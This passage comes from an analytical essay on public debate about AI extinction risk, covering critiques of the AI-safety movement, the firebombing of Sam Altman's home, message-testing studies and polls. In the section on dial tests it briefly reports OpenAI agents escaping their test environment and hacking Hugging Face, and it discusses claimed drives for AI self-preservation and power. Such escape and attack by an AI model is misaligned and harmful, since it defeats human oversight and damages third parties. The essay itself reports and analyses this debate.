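The strongest remaining version of the hypothesis is about institutions with limited attention. A committee has a limited number of hearing days and a newspaper has one lead story, so a new worry can displace an old one there even if individual readers can hold both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

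Even though officials' time is limited, extinction talk doesn't necessarily take time from present harms, because it may also persuade officials to spend more time on AI. For example, a committee might hold ten days of hearings on AI a year, nine of them on present harms. If extinction takes up four of the ten days, at most six are left for present harms. But if the warnings persuade the committee to hold 20 days of hearings, and extinction takes up eight, present harms can get up to 12 days, which is more than the original nine even though their share has fallen from 90% to 60%.

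*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that campaigns about everyday concerns can make AI matter more to voters and so create demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. If so, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

Some officials now put the largest dangers first. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote on X in 2026 that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Taken literally, this ranks deepfakes and biased software lower. But her post took no committee time, and it doesn't show what she would have worked on otherwise.

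Researchers could use Coxon's resignation to test the version of the criticism about editors, because editors did not choose its timing. They could count articles on present harms in the weeks before and after the resignation, then compare outlets that covered it heavily with outlets that barely mentioned it. If the count fell only at the first group, coverage of extinction would be the likely cause.

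Officials are harder to study, but it can be done. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, and a similar survey could include an experiment. Researchers could give legislative staff a briefing on extinction, a briefing on present harms or no briefing, and ask them to divide 20 hearing days among AI and other subjects. If the extinction briefing took days away from deepfakes and hiring software, critics would have good evidence that it distracts officials. If the days came from subjects unrelated to AI, the briefing would be drawing attention away from problems that neither side in this dispute has been defending.

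## The criticism of the movement behind the warnings, and the field's reputation

Timnit Gebru objected that the 2023 pause letter overshadowed present harms, and she also distrusts the movement it came from. In April 2024 she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published this wider criticism in the online journal First Monday. They trace the pursuit of human-level AI, and much of the fear of it, to a set of ideas they consider discriminatory and dangerous. Their criticism is of people and their beliefs, so even if it is correct, the arguments about AI risk could still be sound.

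### The TESCREAL thesis

TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping belief systems. The definitions below follow Brennan's critical reply in Asterisk magazine, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

| Letters | Name | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely |
| E | Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, very different kinds of mind |
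| S | Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term |
| C | Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important things in ethics |

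DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarises the paper, traces the values behind this project to Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The clearest link is Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Transhumanists would use technology, such as genetic engineering, where the earlier eugenicists relied on breeding.

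Gebru and Torres think that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols.

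That advice doesn't depend on the history. Nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is meant to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree. According to Brennan, Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants much the same thing.

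Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, made a related case to general readers in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes a faith that superintelligence, space colonies and the defeat of death will solve every problem, and he argues that it gives billionaires an excuse to ignore ordinary problems. He also questions whether the promises are physically possible. Mars, for example, has toxic soil and very little protection from radiation. This is a good argument against moving there, but someone who accepts it could still think that AI might be dangerous.

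### Which claims survive the replies

Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful for explaining what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would notice that both believed in elections.

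The claim that these communities influenced the AI companies also holds up. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both communities, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong. Habryka wrote in 2024 that the forum's ideas had clearly influenced leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI developers. He had a reason to exaggerate, but he gave details. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early poster on the forum and credits Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning about AGI, with helping to inspire his own work on it.

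The claim about the movement's descent from eugenics is partly true, but it shows much less than Gebru and Torres want it to. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect biased software, and nobody thinks worse of those methods because of him. To show that the eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among AI developers, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about many people. The best-known example is a racist email that Nick Bostrom sent in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. It is a fair reason to ask what other people in the movement believe, but one email can't show how common such prejudices are.

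The ideology also isn't needed to explain the race to build AGI. Companies expect to make a fortune from AGI, and DeepSeek is pursuing it in China too.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Insiders blur the differences too. Scott Alexander, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, once admitted to "slightly conflating" effective altruism, rationalism and "AI doomerism" because separating them was hard work.

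Torres's most serious moral charge concerns longtermism. On Torres's account, longtermists think the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of trillions of future lives, not the deaths of eight billion living people, and so they might sacrifice the living to protect the future. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years has reason enough to worry. The arithmetic supports this. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means an expected loss of

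0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives

without counting a single future person. Longtermism makes the danger seem much more important, but the case for taking it seriously doesn't need it.

Many people outside these communities have had the same fear. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of a coming "catastrophe" in which machines dominated people, about half a century before effective altruism and LessWrong existed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers on neural networks, not in rationalist circles. Steve Bannon campaigns against both transhumanism and superintelligence. The charge of guilt by association therefore fails even on its own terms, because a reader who finds transhumanism repellent can still agree with Bannon or Bengio about the danger.

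### What reporters leave out

Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning rationalism, effective altruism or the few donors who have funded much of the two movements' work on AI. She wants every story about these warnings to explain who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person. For example, she thinks reports on lobbying by the Future of Life Institute should mention that it received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

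News outlets should disclose the relevant affiliations of people who comment on AI risk. Readers of the 2014 op-ed by Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark would have understood it better if The Independent had mentioned the writers' ties to organisations that study the risk. Readers also need to know when someone who dismisses the danger works for an AI company.

Weiss-Blatt is less reliable on how much alarm the media produced. She describes a flood of doomsday coverage in 2023, but the 27-country study of news up to October 2024 found that extinction came up in only about 3% of articles on AI. Readers' preference for alarming stories may be one reason for the mismatch. In one of her own examples, a Guardian writer reported that an article on the worst that AI could do had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best. If people click on alarming stories and share them, those stories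 will make up a much larger share of what people see than of what editors publish.

Weiss-Blatt also writes that "AI doomsayers" want to stop AI "by any means necessary", and lists airstrikes on data centres alongside talk of shooting developers. Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce a treaty, by force if necessary. People can reasonably find that reckless, but it differs from proposing murder, and a reporter who followed her advice about context would have to explain the difference.

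### A community that shares its evidence

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. Their paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors believed a small group of industrialists constrained what computer scientists could publish, so the issue had a critical purpose from the start.

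The researchers examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They use an imaginary student to show how these fit together. She joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Her worry about AI, her career and much of her reading have come from the community. People like her now work across companies, universities and policy organisations. Donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, paid for much of the community's growth.

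Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point more sympathetically. Researchers who worried about extinction avoided academia's drawbacks by working outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths, such as having to satisfy reviewers who didn't share their assumptions.

Anyone can read this network's forums and post criticism there, so "closed" would be too strong a word for it. Someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, where they received three comments, none of which discussed whether the paper was right. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't see its main point, another suggested formatting changes, and the poster explained that someone else had written the paper.

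The existence of such a network doesn't make its members wrong, but it affects how much their agreement should count. Suppose ten respected people each say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true. Someone who started with a 1% estimate, and knew that the ten had reached their opinions independently, should move to

2¹⁰ / (2¹⁰ + 99) ≈ 91%

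But if nine of them had simply adopted the opinion of the tenth, the ten would count as one:

2 / (2 + 99) ≈ 2%

Real experts are only partly independent of one another. Evan Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, before he joined Anthropic, so his warning in September 2026 was less independent of Yudkowsky's than Hinton's was. An outsider who counts worried experts without asking where they got their worries will overestimate the evidence.

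*AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*, a podcast episode, presents a sharper version of Ahmed's claims. The episode's notes describe a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, and attribute much of that urgency to American hostility to China. The claim about China fits executives who say that America must build AGI first, but it fits Yudkowsky and Nate Soares poorly because they want a treaty that would bind both countries.

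### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set a gate alight, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2026) alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, police found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses.

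In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges including attempted murder (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the defence described his condition as acute psychosis. No jury had yet heard the evidence, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026).

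The best evidence about his thinking is an interview he gave in January, before the attack, to Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI. He had become interested in the subject through Yudkowsky, Tegmark and the campaigner Connor Leahy, and he thought their opponents usually failed to answer their arguments. He had already told one of the podcast's reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health-insurance executive. When the interviewer asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference. The interviewer thought him earnest and cogent, but he could still have become seriously ill by April.

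If the allegations are true, the interview and the document are good evidence that the AI-risk arguments helped determine his target. They are much weaker evidence of why he turned to violence when nearly everybody else who accepts the arguments does not. Illness or Mangione's example may have mattered more. In a blog post quoted in SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him, published that week, was another influence. He also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

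### Does alarming language cause violence?

Weiss-Blatt concluded from the case that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence", as she told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, suggests that this can happen because people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Her examples include Islamic State, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski and the Zizians, a group that grew out of the fringe of the rationalist community and has links to six deaths.

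Abrams starts with violent people and looks back for an apocalyptic belief, which leaves out everyone who had the belief and was not violent. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, roughly 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anybody, so the belief is useless for predicting who will be violent. It could still be a cause, since a message that made one listener in ten million violent would produce ten attackers in an audience of 100 million. But nobody has measured such an effect, and there have been too few AI-related attacks to estimate it.

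The campaign groups condemned the attack immediately. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes a statement from PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, wishing Altman and his family safety. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Yudkowsky also condemned the attack. Stop AI, a separate group that blockades and protests at company offices, said Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after he was told it would.

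Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that peaceful organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, likewise points out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody heard their concerns. Their view is as plausible as Weiss-Blatt's theory but no better supported. In November 2025 callers told police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. The group says that it removed him that year and has always been committed to nonviolence.

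Abrams wants companies to be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism". This is hard to do, because a warning about extinction can alarm people even when it is worded calmly. Hubinger's statement in September was measured and gave a probability, and it alarmed far more people than Yudkowsky and Soares's parables. Speakers can at least say how uncertain they are and explain why violence wouldn't help. But Moreno-Gama apparently understood in January that one attack would change little, and if the prosecutors are right, that didn't stop him.

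### The field's reputation

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. Critics use the same label for Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of catastrophe, and for researchers who put the chance at 5%. Readers can learn very little from the label about what someone believes, and it can make a person who has only written papers sound like a fanatic.

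Researchers had felt this kind of pressure before. In a preamble to the May 2023 statement on extinction, the Center for AI Safety said that experts could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to make this easier by showing how many others shared those concerns. About 100 experts contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and which was published in January 2025. They were willing to put their names to a document with "AI safety" in its title, but this didn't imply a fear of extinction, because the report also covers fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

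Surveys give a better idea of when opinion changed. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2016, 49% said yes, compared with 69% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in the autumn of 2023. The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 one after Hinton left Google and signed the May statement. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that most of the increase happened before the best-known scientists spoke out.

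Approving of safety research is also different from wanting to join the field, which the surveys didn't ask about. AI Impacts defined the research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a similarly broad definition, under which research on bias would count. They observe that the field's members often talk as though it were only about catastrophes from future systems. A computer scientist could easily approve of the research as AI Impacts defined it and still avoid a conference where many people discuss p(doom).

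The warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026 didn't win over the movement's critics. In October, according to yomoyomo, the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis was still frustrated with news outlets for not examining what he sees as a cult-like ideology in the AI industry. Gebru compared the industry to a patchwork of cults, with preachers who announce the apocalypse and followers who believe them. Hinton and Bengio had made it harder to dismiss the danger as the obsession of an internet forum, but Hubinger could not do the same for these critics because he was a former MIRI researcher at an AI company, the sort of person they already distrusted.

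## Which arguments spread and which persuade

An argument spreads when people repeat it, and it persuades when someone who hears it changes their mind. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Millions of people may repeat a claim because they find it ridiculous, while a careful explanation might convince a dozen people in a lecture hall and go no further. The effect on public opinion depends on both:

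people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

A television clip that five million people see changes 5,000 minds even if it persuades only one viewer in a thousand, while a talk that persuades a third of its 180 listeners changes 60. Reach can therefore matter more than persuasiveness, and campaigners seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety advocates spent a decade trying to convince elite institutions and are now making videos for social media. It quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, on the "massive awareness gap with the public".

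### Claims that fit into one sentence

In September 2026 Alex Kantrowitz complained in Big Technology that only two opinions about AI risk seemed to be getting attention, that AI has a good chance of killing us all and that saying so is just marketing for the AI companies. He thinks both are wrong. His claim about which opinions get attention was an impression and wasn't based on a count.

Both claims fit into a sentence and require no knowledge of how AI works. The warning often comes with a number, which Kantrowitz says makes guesswork look like mathematics. The reply offers a motive, and everyone already knows that companies want to sell things. Publicity for the warning also spreads the reply. Jacob Coxon denied in his resignation thread that he was part of a marketing stunt, so people who read his warning came across the accusation too.

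Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is much harder to pass on. A reader has to distinguish inventing a technology from using it, learn why factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, and see how this bears on safety. The argument also has no villain and no frightening number. Instrumental convergence has an off-putting name, and people easily confuse it with the cruder idea that machines will lust for power, which Steven Pinker attacked.

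This explanation of why some claims spread is an interpretation. The table lists it alongside the available evidence, none of which measures how often people repeated a claim.

| Claim | What a listener must already understand | Evidence about reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI may kill everyone | Nothing technical | On Kantrowitz's list; searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 but stayed low |
| The warnings are marketing | That companies want to sell things | On Kantrowitz's list |
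| Chatbots have played a part in suicides | Nothing technical | Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 |
| AI will spread slowly, so people can stay in control | The difference between inventing and adopting a technology | Not on Kantrowitz's list |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek survival and power | The difference between a goal and a step towards it | 63% of Field's AI experts had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard it |

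Trippenbach and colleagues charted worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the media widely covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot.

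Searches are a poor measure of how far a claim has spread. Someone who has just read a 22-word statement doesn't need to look it up, and a worried person may type "will AI kill us" instead of "AI extinction". Google also scales each chart to its highest point, so one big story makes everything else look flat. Still, the figures, which end a year before Coxon resigned, suggest that the warnings of 2023 led few people to search for information about regulation.

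People who follow AI closely can easily overestimate what everyone else has heard. In American focus groups held in July and August, most participants knew nothing about the attack on Hugging Face until the researchers told them, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* found a similar gap in Britain. Politicians and other elites like to call AI a journey or a path forward, but that image accounts for only 2.3% of how the public talks about it. Asked for their own words, people mention brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

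People can sometimes pick up an idea without knowing its name. Few of the experts Field surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in advanced AI. That statement is close to the academic argument but not identical, since it would also describe a film in which a computer becomes conscious and decides to defend itself.

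### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's argument in 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and had collected objections from colleagues. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

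*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers for 89 of them.

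The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each range counted as its midpoint. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because the ranges are wide and the median can only move from one midpoint to another.

| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
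|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Newcomers' views changed most, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. But the groups are small. The 60% figure represents nine people, and the experts' decline comes from two.

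Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk about his own book, and he and Kestin had no control group. Nobody knows how these 89 people would have answered the second time if they had spent the hour hearing about something else, or listening to Yann LeCun. Some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. That makes chance a very poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether people moved because the arguments persuaded them or because they were being polite to the speaker.

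The audience was also self-selected. Its average estimate before the talk was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a nearly identical question, though that question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. People rated their earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just heard many striking new ideas might have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would exaggerate the link between being new to the subject and changing one's mind.

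Even so, asking people the same question before and after is better than asking them whether they have changed their minds. Wilson, who advocates public outreach about AI risk, ran a small pilot in which participants read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. At Harvard, where people spent an hour on the subject, 33% raised their estimates. The gap may partly reflect the different audiences, but it is also easy to tell a researcher that a text has made you more concerned.

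The Harvard result plausibly shows what a practised advocate can do in an hour with interested newcomers. Whether the change lasted a week is unknown. Soares also had an easier task than Bengio and Tegmark had at the Munk Debate, because no eminent sceptic was on stage to answer him.

### Experts are harder to move

Field also tested whether reading could change the minds of the AI experts he surveyed. He hoped to learn which arguments persuade experts and which objections keep them unconvinced. He did the work on a fellowship that also supports AI safety researchers.

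A common objection, shared by 42% of his respondents, was that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Far fewer respondents objected to the research itself, with 17% agreeing that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

People also tended to hold several objections together. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were also likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch a bad system off. This may be why a good answer to one objection does little to change someone's mind about the risk. An engineer who learns that a system might resist being switched off can still think such a system is decades away, or that it won't have any goals to defend.

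Field suspects that some of this scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But roughly ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who tend both to know the term and to doubt that an AI could always be turned off. They could account for much of the difference even if learning about scalable oversight changed nobody's mind.

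For the reading test, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts:

- Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the baseline

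Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people continued past the reading, which left about 22 for each text. The result suggests that one short text rarely converts experts, but a test that small could detect only a large effect, so it doesn't show that arguments can't persuade them.

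### Belief and action

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which warnings about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. Most groups ranked that theme last or second to last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

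The researchers have interests of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Its partners were Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers worry about catastrophe themselves and remark that people like them "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But they conclude that campaigns should start from everyday concerns, which is also an argument for the kind of work marketing veterans do.

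Choosing between messages only ranks them, so one would come last even if all of them were stirring. Each theme was also tested with only three sentences. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme might also have done better with three better sentences.

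The paper's explanation is that people avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It acknowledges that these ideas come from research on other subjects and that it has no direct evidence they apply to AI. The claim about death is the hardest to accept as it stands. If people push away reminders of death, Hoes and Gilardi's readers should have dismissed the headlines about extinction, but the headlines made them think extinction more plausible.

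A British trial offers stronger evidence about action. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, tested how reading about different harms from AI affected the willingness of 3,467 adults to act. It assigned them at random and registered its plans in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, summarises the results. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index compares topics with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a statement of intent, but the total doesn't show which topics produced the signatures.

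Social Change Lab isn't neutral about how its work is used either. Its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a budget for a workshop with practitioners.

Extinction came last in both the British and American tests, and the result is more credible because they used different methods. The results differed much more on which arguments work. Jobs came first in America but were well behind environmental harms in Britain, and the American test had no environmental messages. A campaigner who read only one of these studies could easily choose the wrong subject for the other country.

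The Forum post suggests that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. A data centre has a specific location and a planning committee can reject it, whereas someone frightened of extinction has no obvious place to go and nobody local to complain to. The post compares about 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the post's explanation is sensible.

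Opponents of the warnings have used such results too. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a large British message test, apparently the same one, as showing that the extinction argument has "largely failed", and credits a community that "beat it back". The trial can't support that explanation, because it compared topics at one moment and didn't test whether rebuttals had weakened any of them. It also measured willingness to act, so a participant who did nothing after reading about extinction may still have believed the argument.

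### Incidents, optimism and *The AI Doc*

Engagious ran dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The scripts began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then turned to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation. In July, the argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

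By August the writers had replaced the three executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering. They began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In these groups, a story about something that had already happened did much more to change opinions than a warning from a famous executive, though such a warning is ideal for a headline.

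The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because Engagious didn't assign people at random to the two scripts and changed other lines at the same time. For example, the August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it said that AI was dehumanising rather than that it made people stupid. The summary also reads as advice to a campaign for regulation and names no sponsor. Still, the result agrees with *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an account of a test with stories written in 2023, which found that vivid stories may raise concern, especially if they have a human face. Field's experts, however, showed no such preference for Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario.

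The July groups supported all six proposed measures, such as compulsory incident reporting and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to persuade people of the extinction risk to win support for these rules. A treaty to halt AI development would be different, because it makes little sense unless the danger is enormous.

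Optimistic messages have done badly in some tests. Engagious also tested a script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe much of it. They doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. In Britain, Diffusion.Au found that hopeful messages that named nobody responsible and contained no concrete plan did well at first but badly once people thought about them.

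These studies test enthusiasm for AI, which is very different from scepticism about extinction. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical without promising miracle cures. A fair test would show one group the claim that AI may kill everyone, a second group the same claim followed by the charge that it is marketing, and a third the claim followed by the argument that AI will be adopted slowly. Researchers could ask people how likely they think extinction is, immediately and again a month later. They could also ask people to explain what they had read to a friend, to see which reply is more likely to be passed on.

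Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in March 2026, tried to combine fear and hope by covering both the possibilities of AI and the potential disasters. The trailer emphasises the disasters. Abrams quotes a speaker in it who knows people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school".

An older experiment suggests what such a mixture might do. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, gave students news articles that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both or as neither. Those who read the article with both had stronger positive emotions, but she found no other effects on their feelings or opinions about AI. A film that worked the same way would leave its viewers happier but no more or less convinced of the danger. But a short article that students read in 2018 is an uncertain guide to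 a feature film that people choose to watch.

Before Roher's film came out, Trippenbach and colleagues discussed a film that did affect public opinion, the 1983 nuclear war drama *The Day After*. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. No comparable event involving AI had happened by March 2026. The attack on Hugging Face in July killed nobody and was tiny by comparison, but it gave people something real to picture.

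## What the public believes, and how much it cares

Between late May and October 2026, at least four polls asked Americans about the danger AI poses to humanity's survival. In one, 27% thought extinction was likely, and in another, 73% were concerned about it. Much of that gap is due to the polls asking different questions.

### How answer options make a headline

The London firm Public First ran one of these polls for Politico, questioning 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the shares for the three most worried answers. AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, according to 17%, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Adding from the top gives

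17% + 20% = 37% who see at least a significant risk

37% + 26% = 63% who see at least a moderate risk

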